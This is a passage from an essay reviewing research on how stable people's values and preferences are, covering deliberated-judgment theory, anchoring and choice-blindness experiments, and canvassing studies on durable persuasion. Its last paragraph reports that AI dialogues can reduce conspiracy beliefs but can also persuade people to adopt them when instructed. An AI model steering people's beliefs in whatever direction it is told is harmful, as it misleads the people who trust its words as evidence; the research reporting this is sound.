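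The reply is fair as far as consistency goes. Strohmaier and Messerli resist the wider conclusion, because some sources of change seem irrational in themselves, as when the weather makes someone lose interest in their partner. Sources also matter to the rule of least change, since one of Grüne-Yanoff's reasons for it was that old preferences preserve past reasoning. If the councillor preferred the pool after years of dealing with residents' complaints, that is a reason to disturb the preference as little as possible. There is much less reasoning to preserve if she preferred it because the pool's contractor had taken her to lunch.

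## The view that stable values are those no further argument would overturn

The rules for revising preferences work the same way whether the councillor came to rank the bus above the pool for good reasons or because of a clever speech. Cailloux and Meinard offer a way to tell which of her judgments deserve weight. They wrote for decision analysts, who advise clients on choices, and wanted them to recommend only what the client would endorse after hearing the other side. On their account, a judgment is well grounded for the councillor if an argument supports it and she would never accept another argument as defeating that one.

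### Support and trumping

The analyst starts with a topic, T, the set of propositions on which the client wants to take a stance. The councillor's topic might contain "the council should fund the bus" and "the council should fund the pool". The arguments she could use form another set, S\*. Cailloux and Meinard count anything as an argument if someone can use it to support a proposition or undermine such support.

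They allow two readings of S\*. On the practical reading, it contains the arguments available around the time of the decision. On the ideal reading, it contains every argument anyone could raise, including those nobody has discovered. The analyst knows only part of S\* on either reading. The practical reading is easier to work with, but a judgment may survive only because few arguments are available. The same can happen in groups. In a simulation, Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025, *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*) found that members with limited information may reach a consensus that full information would have prevented.

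How the councillor reacts to an argument may depend on which other arguments she has in mind, or on her mood. Cailloux and Meinard call everything that determines her reactions at a given moment her perspective. They assume only that she can move from one perspective to another, and don't try to describe anyone's perspective. They then define two relations.

- An argument s supports a proposition t if she thinks that she should endorse t if s holds. She can think this while doubting s.
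- An argument s₂ trumps another, s₁, if she thinks that s₂ makes s₁ ineffective. They write s₂ ▷∃ s₁ if she thinks so in at least one perspective, and s₂ ▷∀ s₁ if she thinks so in all of them.

Suppose a planner argues for the pool because it beats the bus on every criterion on the council's list. Someone replies that the list leaves out fairness and that the bus is fairer. If the councillor cares about fairness in some perspectives but not in others, the reply trumps the planner's argument in the ▷∃ sense but not in the ▷∀ sense.

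### Decisive arguments

An argument is decisive for someone if no argument in S\* trumps it in any of her perspectives. Some decisive arguments are so simple that she would always accept them, while others are long because they answer objections in advance.

Cailloux and Meinard illustrate this with a man wondering whether it will rain tomorrow. He accepts that the forecast of rain supports "it will rain". But he also thinks, at least sometimes, that another argument trumps this one, namely that forecasts are often wrong. He would accept in turn that forecasts are more often right than wrong, and nothing trumps that. The first argument is not decisive, because the second trumps it. A longer argument might be decisive: the forecast predicts rain, and although it may be mistaken, forecasts are right more often than not, so there is enough reason to expect rain.

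The remaining definitions build on this one.

- A proposition is justifiable if a decisive argument supports it.
- A proposition is untenable if, for every argument that supports it, some decisive argument trumps that argument in all perspectives.
- A situation is clear-cut if every proposition in the topic is either justifiable or untenable.
- The person's deliberated judgment is the set of propositions in the topic that are justifiable.

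If the longer argument is decisive for the man, "it will rain" belongs to his deliberated judgment, even if he has never heard the argument and would now say that it won't rain. Cailloux and Meinard therefore call such propositions justifiable rather than justified. The standards are still his own, because his reactions make the argument decisive.

Two incompatible propositions can both be justifiable. If one forecaster predicts rain, another predicts a dry day, and someone trusts them equally and has no other evidence, then "it will rain" and "it will not rain" may both belong to his deliberated judgment. Cailloux and Meinard don't regard him as incoherent. They think an analyst should tell him that his reasons don't settle the matter. A deliberated judgment can therefore be stable without settling which project a councillor should fund. A proposition can also be neither justifiable nor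 untenable, if every argument for it has a counter-argument but at least one of those arguments has no decisive counter-argument.

### Testing a judgment that nobody can observe

To observe the councillor's deliberated judgment directly, an analyst would have to watch her react in every perspective she could have. He can only present two arguments and ask whether one trumps the other. If she says it does, he knows that it does in at least one perspective, her current one, but not whether it does in all of them.

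Cailloux and Meinard get round this by having the analyst build a model of her judgment and try to refute it. The model lists the propositions he thinks she would endorse, with arguments for them and replies to objections. It is operationally valid if it meets three requirements:

- she agrees that each argument he uses supports the proposition he uses it for;
- whenever she thinks a counter-argument trumps one of those arguments, he has a reply that she agrees trumps the counter-argument;
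- whenever an argument supports a proposition that he has left out, he has a counter-argument that she agrees trumps it.

He can check any single case by asking her a question. But the requirements cover every argument in S\*, so, much like a scientist testing a general law, he can never finish checking, and one objection he can't answer would refute the model.

### Four conditions and a theorem

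Passing this test means little unless the councillor's reactions to arguments have some regularity. Cailloux and Meinard state four conditions.

- Answerability: if s′ trumps s in some perspectives but not in others, then some argument trumps s′. She never wavers about the force of an argument that has no counter-argument.
- Closure under reinstatement: suppose s₂ trumps s₁, but a decisive argument s₃ always trumps s₂. Then there is an argument that can do everything s₁ did, that s₂ does not trump, and that has no new counter-arguments. The longer argument about the forecast is an example.
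- Bounded width: no argument has infinitely many counter-arguments.
- Bounded length: there is no endless chain of arguments in which each trumps the next. This also rules out circles.

Their Theorem 1 is that if all four conditions hold, then the situation is clear-cut, an operationally valid model exists, and every such model gives the person's deliberated judgment exactly.

The proof starts from the decisive arguments. Because chains come to an end, some arguments have no counter-arguments, and these are decisive. Answerability ensures that if a decisive argument trumps another argument in one perspective, it does so in all of them, so the trumped argument is permanently ruled out.

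If an argument's counter-arguments have all been defeated, closure under reinstatement lets us replace the argument with a version that answers one of them, then replace that version with one that answers another. Bounded width ensures that this takes a finite number of steps. The last version has no counter-arguments left, so it is decisive. Bounded length ensures that the process reaches every argument. Each argument therefore has either a decisive argument against it or a decisive replacement, so each proposition is either untenable or justifiable.

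This also explains why the analyst's test works under these conditions. If his model contains a reply to every counter-argument to s, none of those counter-arguments is decisive. So s has a decisive replacement, and the proposition s supports is justifiable. If his model contains a counter-argument to every argument for a proposition, no decisive argument supports that proposition, which makes it untenable in a clear-cut situation.

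Closure under reinstatement is a strong assumption, because a longer argument gives an opponent more to attack. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* summarises related experiments by Rahwan and colleagues, who showed people an argument, then a second that defeated it, then a third that defeated the second. People accepted the first argument again, but less strongly than before. This suggests that answering an objection may not restore all of an argument's force, though the experiments didn't test whether a single longer argument would attract new objections.

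### When the councillor's verdict depends on her mood

Suppose the councillor knows only two relevant arguments. One is that the council should fund the bus because some passengers have no other way to reach the hospital. The other is that it should fund the pool because far more residents use it. Just after visiting a relative in the hospital, she thinks the hospital argument makes the argument about numbers ineffective. After a sunny afternoon at the pool, she thinks the reverse.

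Each argument trumps the other from some perspective, so the two form a circle and the bounded length condition fails. The other three conditions hold, including answerability, which allows her to waver here because each argument has a counter-argument. Neither argument is decisive, so neither project is justifiable. Neither project is untenable either, because that would also take a decisive argument. Her deliberated judgment is therefore empty.

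The analyst might not notice. If he interviews her after the hospital visit, using a model whose answer is "bus", she will agree that the argument about the hospital supports the bus and trumps the argument about the pool, so his model is operationally valid. A model whose answer is "pool" would also be operationally valid if another analyst tested it by interviewing her after the afternoon at the pool. The two models give opposite answers, and she has no deliberated judgment for either to match.

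With a circle like this, her verdict isn't guaranteed to be stable, but it may still be. Suppose a colleague tells her that no number of swimmers makes up for a patient who misses dialysis, and she would agree with this on any day. If the remark is decisive for her and always trumps the argument about numbers, the pool is untenable. If an argument that combines the hospital passengers with the colleague's remark is also decisive, the bus is justifiable. The original two arguments still trump each other in different moods, but this no longer affects her verdict.

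### Relaxing the conditions

Cailloux and Meinard admit that the conditions of Theorem 1 are "quite heroic". Some arguments in S\* are so badly worded that they could confuse anyone into accepting a circle of arguments that trump one another. Their Theorem 2 reaches the same conclusions from conditions on a smaller set of arguments, which they call clear and covering. The analyst can ignore any argument outside this set if arguments within the set trump it or can replace it, provided that no decisive argument in the set trumps them. The analyst can also allow infinitely many counter-arguments if a limited number of replies answers them all. If opponents claim that the bus will cost £200,001, or £200,002, and so on, one reply about the budget may be enough. Circles among arguments outside the set do not affect the result. In the councillor's case, the colleague's remark and the combined argument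 make up such a set.

Theorem 2 also means that when new arguments turn up, the analyst doesn't have to test his model again if he can show that his set still covers the topic.

Cailloux and Meinard work through an invented case of a politician writing her election programme. She wonders whether to propose spending more on biodiversity, so that it ranks above relations with foreign countries in the state budget. A large survey, designed to track the preferences people express when they vote, found that citizens would rank it there. This supports the proposal by suggesting that voters would back it. An analyst finds two objections in the literature. One is that the survey's measure is very rough compared with standard economic valuations. The other is that biodiversity as such is too abstract to value, and economists do better to value concrete projects.

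The analyst also finds replies to the objections. People don't make everyday decisions about biodiversity, so their preferences about it are probably rough, and a very precise figure would be misleading. Abstract ideas also influence many people's decisions, so it makes sense to ask how much people value such ideas. The analyst asks the politician whether the survey supports the proposal, whether each objection trumps it, and whether each reply trumps the objection. If she agrees with his model throughout and no other argument makes a difference, the proposal belongs to her deliberated judgment.

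The example depends mostly on the last proviso. Any slight rewording of an objection would be another argument that trumps the original one, so the example needs Theorem 2. The analyst's list must also cover whatever she would think of. In one of the experiments described below, 19 of 62 students added an argument or comment when asked whether the debate had left out anything important.

Cailloux and Meinard suggest that an analyst could treat the conditions as axioms about reasoning, as hypotheses to test on people, or as rules that the client agrees to follow. If answerability were such a rule, the councillor would promise not to change her mind because of her mood. That promise is stricter than the formal condition, which her changes of mood did not violate. It would also remove the circularity, but only by leaving her to decide which of her moods to trust.

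### Theories of deliberated preference

Cailloux and Meinard wrote that their framework would fulfill its promise only if researchers applied it empirically. Two later works deal mainly with method. In *On justifying the norms underlying decision support*, Meinard and Cailloux (2020) recommend practical rules by which an analyst and a client can decide together whether to adopt a norm that underlies a recommendation. In *Falsifiability of theories of deliberated preferences*, a talk on work in progress, Cailloux (2023) asks what a researcher could learn by watching people respond to arguments.

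In the talk, Cailloux replaces trumping with something easier to observe: what a person chooses after hearing certain arguments in a certain order. An argument is now decisive for an option if she chooses that option whenever the argument is among the last two she has heard, so no single further argument changes her mind. Her deliberated preference is the option that has a decisive argument in its favour, if there is one. Two options can't both have a decisive argument, because if she heard one for the bus followed by one for the pool, she would have to choose both.

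The order of the arguments matters in this version, but a researcher can't test both orders on the same person, because nobody can unhear an argument. Once the councillor has heard about the hospital and then about the number of swimmers, we can't find out what she would have chosen had she heard them in the reverse order. We could try the reverse order on a colleague, but we would have to assume that the two react alike.

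A useful theory would let us infer someone's deliberated preference from a few of her reactions. An example is "anyone who chooses the bus after hearing these two arguments has a deliberated preference for the bus". Cailloux calls such theories indicative. He states that if there are at least two arguments, no indicative theory is verifiable, meaning that no set of observations could prove it true. The difficulty is that the person might react differently to some sequence that nobody has tried. (The statement seems to need an exception. If everyone in a small group chose the pool after hearing the two arguments, the theory would be true of them, but only because it would say nothing about them.)

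Researchers would therefore have to look for theories that they could prove false. Cailloux calls a theory falsifiable if, whenever it is false, some possible observation would reveal this. "Everyone chooses the bus after hearing about the hospital" is falsifiable. "This councillor would choose the bus if she heard only about the hospital, or if she heard only about taxi fares" is not, because disproving it would take both tests and we can run only one of them on her. He leaves open whether people might react to arguments in ways that leave no true theory both indicative and falsifiable. If they did, a person could have a deliberated preference that researchers had no reliable way to discover.

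### Reflective equilibrium and two objections

Cailloux and Meinard took the idea of a judgment that survives new arguments from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. Goodman argued that we justify the rules of inference by adjusting rules and particular inferences to each other. We give up a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Rawls applied this to justice. A person compares her principles with her considered judgments about particular cases and revises either until they fit, a result Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

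Cailloux and Meinard keep the stability of reflective equilibrium, but say they don't claim to capture the rest of the idea. For example, a deliberated judgment can contain contradictory propositions, whereas a person in reflective equilibrium has made her judgments fit together.

Critics of reflective equilibrium have long objected that where people end up may depend on where they start. Someone who begins with confident judgments about individual rights may settle into one equilibrium, and someone who begins with judgments about total welfare into another. Each would be stable, and neither person would have a reason to change her view. Cailloux and Meinard partly answer this objection for a single person. They require a decisive argument to hold up in all her perspectives, whatever she heard first, so path dependence alone can't make an argument decisive. But if there are decisive arguments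 for two incompatible projects, her vote may still depend on which argument she hears. Two councillors with different histories may also have opposite deliberated judgments. Cailloux and Meinard can accept this, since they set out to find what a particular client would endorse, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes judgments that survive every argument are also correct.

The other objection is that an argument may win by rhetoric. For Cailloux and Meinard, whether one argument trumps another depends only on how the person sees them, and they explicitly set aside whether she ought to see them that way. If a speaker tells the councillor a story so moving that no other argument could ever outweigh it for her, the story is decisive for her, even if it has little to do with buses.

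They can reply that S\* also contains arguments about the speech. Someone might point out that the story concerned a different town, or that she would not have been convinced if she had read it in a report. If she accepts either point in even one perspective, the story is not decisive. The reply works well against tricks that people disown once they notice them. It is less convincing when the speaker has also persuaded her to distrust anyone who criticises him, because she may then dismiss all these arguments.

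An analyst could exclude rhetoric by requiring arguments to meet an independent standard, such as logical validity. But the result would then no longer rest only on the client's own standards, and Cailloux and Meinard want to avoid paternalism. It is also unclear what the standard should be. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* discusses cases in which people's choices depend strongly on factors that seem to have little to do with their goals. People then choose inconsistently across contexts, and it isn't obvious which choice is correct, or even how to define "correct". Defining the correct choice as the one a decisive argument supports would settle some cases, but not that of the councillor with two moods, who has no decisive argument.

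### Arguments that appeal to different values

In Cailloux and Meinard's framework, values appear only through their effect on which arguments trump which. Trevor Bench-Capon, who studies artificial intelligence and law, gave them a separate place in 2003 in what he called value-based argumentation. Each argument promotes a value, and an audience is a ranking of the values. Some arguments attack others, but an attack doesn't always succeed. In symbols, for an audience a,

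A defeats B ⇔ A attacks B, and a does not rank val(B) above val(A),

where val(A) is the value that A promotes.

The audience can accept a set of arguments together if none of them defeats another and, between them, they defeat every outside argument that defeats any of them. Bench-Capon calls the largest such sets preferred extensions. An argument is objectively acceptable if it belongs to every preferred extension for every audience, and subjectively acceptable if it belongs to at least one for some audience.

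Suppose the argument from the number of swimmers promotes popularity, the argument from the hospital passengers promotes access, and each attacks the other. An audience that ranks access higher accepts only the hospital argument, and one that ranks popularity higher accepts only the swimmer argument. Both arguments are therefore subjectively acceptable, but neither is objectively acceptable. The councillor with two moods counts as two audiences. An objectively acceptable argument resembles a decisive one, but it must succeed under every ranking of the values, while a decisive argument must succeed only in the perspectives that one person could have.

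*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports four experiments that tested Bench-Capon's model on students in Argentina. In the first two, the students judged arguments about the right to life and the right to property in a case where a diabetic who has lost her insulin enters an acquaintance's house and takes the acquaintance's insulin. In the third, one argument was that a defendant should be convicted because the evidence shows he was responsible, and the other was that the court can't use the evidence because it was obtained illegally. The experimenters compared Bench-Capon's model with a simpler rule, under which people accept arguments that promote the value they prefer and ignore which arguments attack which.

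| Experiment | Students | Correct predictions, Bench-Capon's model | Correct predictions, preferred value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (insulin) | 64 | 69.6% | 71.9% |
| 2 (insulin) | 62 | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| 3 (illegal evidence) | 56 | 49.1% | 59.8% |

The experimenters concluded that acceptance depended more on values than on attacks. The first two experiments give this little support, since the difference in the first was small and Bench-Capon's model did better in the second. The third gives stronger support. Nothing attacks the argument about illegality, so on Bench-Capon's model every audience should accept it. Someone who cares more about evidence than about legality should accept both arguments, because the attack on the argument for conviction fails. But 45 per cent of the students chose only the argument for conviction, while 27 per cent chose only the argument about illegality and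 14 per cent chose both. Of the nine in the main comparison who ranked evidence above legality, eight chose only the argument for conviction. They seem to have rejected the argument about illegality as well as resisting its attack.

The experimenters warn against relying too much on so few scenarios. They also point out that the students may have seen the two arguments as attacking each other, in which case Bench-Capon's model would give the same answer as the simpler rule. This is plausible, since "convict him" and "you can't use that evidence" sound like opposing positions.

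If people do judge arguments this way, the councillor who tells Cailloux and Meinard's analyst that the hospital argument trumps the argument about swimmers may be reporting only that she ranks access above popularity. The analyst could still find out which project she would endorse by her own standards, but her verdict would be only as stable as that ranking, and such rankings can change. In the fourth experiment, 74 students judged two debates about a trial. The debates had the same structure but opposite conclusions. About a fifth of the students changed how they weighed evidence against legality from one debate to the other, mostly in the defendant's favour.

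## The view that values are partly formed in the exchange

Before the debate, the councillor may have had no view on how many swimmers it is worth disappointing to get one patient to hospital, and she may have formed one while she listened. Psychologists call such preferences constructed. If hers was constructed, the speakers did not reveal or overturn a value she already held, and an analyst who looks for her deliberated judgment may be wrong to assume that she has one to find.

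### Arbitrary prices, sensible differences

The best-known evidence comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their own social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of these answers led to real sales, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. Students whose digits were above the median named prices 57 to 107 per cent higher than the rest, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet nearly all of them valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness,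 because people respond sensibly to differences between products but start from an arbitrary level.

Students might have taken the number as a hint about products they didn't know well. The next experiments therefore used something people could sample in full, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. After hearing it for 30 seconds, some of the 132 participants said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. All then stated, nine times, the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise. They asked for more when the noise lasted longer, but the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. The gap did not narrow noticeably with practice.

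Bidding in a market didn't remove the effect of the starting question either. In another experiment, 53 students in groups of six to eight bid against one another to be paid for hearing the noise. Bids within each group converged over the nine rounds, but groups first asked about 10 cents stayed far below those first asked about a dollar. The average payments were 8 cents and 59 cents. Someone who watched only one group might have concluded from its members' agreement that they had found out what the noise was worth.

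Ariely and colleagues also tested whether the first number matters more than later ones. They played 44 students three different noises, asking about 10, 50 and then 90 cents, or the same amounts in reverse order. By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three numbers, but students who had started at 90 cents still asked for 63 cents, while those who had started at 10 asked for 45. The order would not have mattered to a Bayesian who treated the numbers as evidence.

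Their explanation is that a person often has a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact one. Suppose she would pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If someone offers it at $25, whatever she answers becomes a precedent. If she says yes, she will also pay $25 for a better bottle. Her later choices may be perfectly transitive, because she remembers the earlier ones and stays consistent with them. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, goes further, reporting three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

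### Weaker effects in later studies

Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, reran the experiment with 10 and 50 cents. They found a gap about half the original size, which chance could easily have produced (p = 0.253). Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), who write the blog Data Colada, objected in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the result was too noisy to count as a failure to replicate. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less, so a low number had little room to pull them down. In percentage terms, the results were consistent with both no effect and an effect larger than the original. Uri repeats the social security experiment with his own students every year, and all three reported a successful replication by another team that used real purchases.

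*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) nonetheless describes the results on preferences as inconsistent across studies. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), which combines 53 studies of prices, likewise notes that early studies found strong effects and later ones weaker effects. A much wider meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, finds a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the number is random or people have incentives to answer well. The social security experiment had both a random number and such incentives, so its striking figures are probably not typical.

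Independent replications matter more here because of problems with another of Ariely's papers, written with a different co-author. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* reports that a journal withdrew the 2002 article, which was about deadlines, after signs of data tampering. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged serious anomalies in the data and wrote that he could not resolve the questions about them from his surviving records.

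The evidence supports the claim that an irrelevant number can sometimes change what people will pay, but it does not show that most prices people name reflect no underlying preference.

### Practice, and what it might uncover

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people already have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. Hoeffler and Ariely take a middle position in *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), arguing that people construct preferences when something is new to them and that these preferences settle with experience.

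In one of their studies, 39 students chose a microwave oven from a set of three, twelve times over, and then rated all six ovens in the study. In the first six choices, they picked an oven that they later rated below another in the set 60 per cent of the time. In the last six, they did so 49 per cent of the time. They also chose faster and became more confident about how much price, capacity and power mattered. (Someone who chose at random would contradict the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so the practised students were still not very consistent.)

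The trend suggests that the students were discovering preferences they already had, but it would also appear if they were making up their preferences as they went along and sticking to their earlier choices. The ratings came last, so in either case the later choices would agree better with them.

Hoeffler and Ariely also studied effort by having 84 students listen to unpleasant noises for points that counted towards their pay. One group began with hard choices, in which a louder noise might be shorter or earn more points. Another began with easy choices, in which one noise was as loud and as long as the other but earned fewer points. When both groups then faced the same hard choices, the students who had started with easy ones felt surer of their preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that the students who had started with hard choices had more stable preferences, but this is less well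 established than the difference in confidence, because the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of inconsistent choices. A councillor who has only voted on one-sided questions may likewise feel sure of her priorities because nothing has tested them.

### Defending the opposite answer

People who make up a price for listening to a noise might still have firm moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The survey was on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper covered some of the statements. When people turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the board and exposed reversed versions of those statements beside the same ratings. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be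 forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

The experimenter asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, even though they could easily have said they had misread the question, as many others did. Three raters then judged the explanations without knowing the original answers. They agreed unanimously that 53 per cent of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

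Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment, in which people explained why they had chosen a face they had actually turned down, and missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) write in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated the effect in various domains, and that people can come to like the swapped-in option more, at least for the next few seconds.

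The result doesn't show that the people in the park had no opinions, and Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that half of all Swedes have no real attitudes on the most prominent moral issues of the day. A person who sees her own mark on a page has good reason to think she meant it, and may look for the reasons she must have had. The researchers explained the trick to everyone afterwards, so we can't know from the study whether the new views would have lasted. The study does show that being able to give good reasons for a view is weak evidence of having held it beforehand.

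### Whether central values are safer

A defender of settled values can reply that unstable answers to unfamiliar questions show little about the things people care about most. The survey partly supports this. People noticed a reversal more often when their original rating was stronger, and politically active people noticed reversals more often on current issues than on abstract principles. But nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9, and people who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing them than others. Overall, people were no better at noticing reversals on abstract principles, which many would call the core of their morality, than on current issues. If some values resist this kind of reversal, asking people how strongly they feel is a poor way to find them.

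The experiments with noise support the reply better. The students' starting number changed the payment they wanted, but not where they ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. However, Ariely and colleagues also asked 59 people to choose between the noise and an unpleasant drink of vinegar and Gatorade. To avoid the drink, people would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise if their first question had mentioned one minute, and 162 seconds if it had mentioned three. People may therefore know that both things are bad, and that more of either is worse, without having a settled rate for trading one for the other.

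The councillor could be in this position. She is sure that it is better to serve more residents and better to leave fewer patients stranded. Suppose the pool has 3,000 users and the bus has 150 passengers with no other way to travel. She should fund the bus if one stranded passenger counts for more than 20 swimmers, but she has never decided how many swimmers a passenger counts for. If the first speaker asks whether one passenger is worth five swimmers, she might settle on a rate of 10 and fund the pool. If he asks whether one passenger is worth a hundred, she might settle on 40 and fund the bus. She would then apply the same rate to the library and the minibus, and her colleagues would take it for a long-held principle.

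### Values for things nobody has considered

Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that people cannot avoid forming values. Their minds are limited, so they do not start life with a picture of everything they will meet. Sooner or later they face something they have never considered and have to form an attitude towards it. Modern contraception, for instance, raised new questions about sex, marriage and the role of women, and artificial wombs may do the same for parenthood.

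Ammann answers the objection that these attitudes were latent all along by proposing that a change of values is genuine only if it could have gone another way. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. The early dislike fits both outcomes, so neither view was already latent in it.

The test needs a restriction, because a change of belief could also have turned out differently. If the bus report had said "few", the councillor who read it would have kept her preference for the pool. We should therefore ask whether her values could have developed differently given the same information.

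A fixed standard can cover cases nobody foresaw, much as the rules of addition cover sums nobody has done, so novelty alone doesn't show that a new value has formed either. If the councillor wants to prevent serious harm, she can weigh the ambulance calls the nurse described, even though she had never thought of them. She has to form a new value only where her existing standards don't settle the question, perhaps because she has never asked herself whether a small delay for many strangers matters as much as a missed appointment for one known patient. Ammann's argument works for cases like that, but we can't infer from it how common they are.

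Another objection is that only shallow values change. A man who comes to love poetry may have found a new source of pleasure, and he already valued pleasure. Ammann replies that a theorist can always claim that some deeper value stayed fixed, and that "pleasure" is too abstract to predict whether the same man will come to love jazz. Economists who explain every change by prices and information face a similar objection.

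Ammann also draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which a person works towards a value that she cannot yet fully appreciate. Someone might keep trying haute cuisine in the hope of learning to enjoy it. Callard describes such a person's grasp of its value as "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect". The councillor would be an aspirant if she rode the bus every week because she suspected that her colleagues saw something in the service that she was missing. Boissonnet and colleagues' model does not fit her well, because it assumes that she has already ranked all the sets of attributes she might care about. An aspirant can't yet do that, since she only partly understands the value she is working towards.

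Other people can help her understand it. In Ammann's example, a friend who can explain in detail what she finds in a poem gives the beginner more to aim at than one who calls poetry an effective way to get pleasure. Even so, a supporter of Plott could say that the bus rides uncovered a concern the councillor had always had.

### Telling formation from discovery

The two views make different predictions about people with different starting points. If people discover preferences they already have, their starting points should matter less as they gain experience. If people form their preferences in the exchange, each person should become more consistent, but groups that started from different points should still differ.

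An experimenter could randomly divide councillors into two groups and begin by asking one group about five swimmers and the other about a hundred. Both groups would then hear the same speeches, work through the same practice budgets and see the same consequences. The experimenter would measure their beliefs as well as their exchange rates, in case they had taken the opening question as information, and would test them again months later. The councillors would have to answer privately, since the auctions show that people who see one another's bids can converge on an arbitrary figure.

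The noise experiments come close to this design, and their results favour formation. But the experiments lasted about 25 minutes, and finding no convergence over nine rounds does not show that people would never converge. The microwave study cannot settle the question, because it did not give students different starting points.

Convergence would not be conclusive evidence that people had discovered preferences they already held. Hoeffler and Ariely point out that new beer drinkers tend to like light, sweet beers, while experienced drinkers tend to prefer bitter ones. Two groups of beginners might therefore end up with the same taste because drinking beer changes most people in the same way. On Ammann's test, a change that could not have gone differently counts as the unfolding of a latent value, but it seems odd to say that someone who disliked her first bitter beer had a preference for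 it all along.

A value that someone forms during a debate can be as stable afterwards as one she held before it. If the two groups of councillors stayed apart, each might still keep its new exchange rate whatever arguments it heard.

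## What argument changes in people, and how long it lasts

The noise experiments were short, and the participants had no prior opinions about the noise. Other researchers have argued with people about matters they already cared about, then followed up months later. We can learn a fair amount from these studies about how long persuasion lasts, but it is harder to tell whether it changed anyone's values. Most of the studies measured attitudes, such as agreement with a policy, and an attitude can change when either a belief or a value changes.

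### Conversations on the doorstep

Campaigners rarely change how people vote. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate. Two years earlier, they had found a much larger effect on prejudice.

*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) describes an experiment in which 56 canvassers in South Florida talked with voters about transgender people for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked each voter to recall being judged for being different, and to see transgender people's experiences in that light. A control group talked about recycling instead. The 501 voters who came to the door then received surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit. The conversations about transgender people raised warmth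 towards them by about 10 points on a standard survey scale, and the groups still differed in acceptance three months later.

The researchers also tested whether the change would withstand an opposing message. Six weeks after the visits, they showed everyone an advertisement attacking laws that protect transgender people from discrimination. Support for such a law fell in both groups, but on a scale from −3 to +3 the gap between them was 0.40 after the advertisement, compared with 0.36 before it. By three months the advertisement's effect had disappeared and the gap was 0.30. The evidence for the last two gaps is fairly weak, since they were significant only on a one-tailed test.

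The first two surveys, at three days and three weeks, showed no difference in support for the law between the people who had the conversations and the control group. A difference appeared once the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question, because the control group was less supportive when it knew whom the law would protect. If the researchers had kept the original wording, they would have concluded that the conversations had no effect on that support.

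Three later experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, found smaller effects of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations (Kalla and Broockman, 2019, *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*). An effect of 0.08 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. In the experiment on unauthorised immigrants, the effect lasted at least four months. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports that, a week after similar conversations about jail policy, support for jailing fewer people had increased, but the effects held up poorly after a counter-message and after six months.

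### Stories and facts

In the experiment on immigrants, canvassers gave some voters only arguments. They gave others the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories with them and listened without judging. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. Kalla and Broockman suggest that people resist arguments because giving way means admitting a mistake, and that stories are harder to argue with. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) later distinguished several ways of using stories and found support for "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experience of someone from the other group.

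A story also contains information, so it may persuade people without changing their values. A voter who hears how an immigrant family lives may learn something he hadn't learned from statistics, and still want the same things as before. This may not mean, then, that stories change people's values and arguments don't.

Facts have also persuaded people in conversations with AI. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI then answered that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A conspiracy theory is a claim about the world, so this is the easiest kind of persuasion for the belief-only view to explain. However, Costello and other colleagues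 reported in 2026 that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. If an AI can persuade people in whichever direction it is instructed to, those people are probably misjudging how much evidence its words provide.

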